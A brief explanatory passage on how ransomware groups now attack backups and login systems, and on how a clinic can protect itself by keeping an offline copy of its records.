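Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now also try to prevent recovery by attacking backups and login systems, so that owners have nothing to restore from and may be unable to use their own emergency accounts. A clinic can protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a recent copy of its records disconnected from the network, where an intruder can't reach it with a password or a zero-day. If the thief had already copied the records, patients would still lose their privacy, but the clinic could wipe every machine and reopen.
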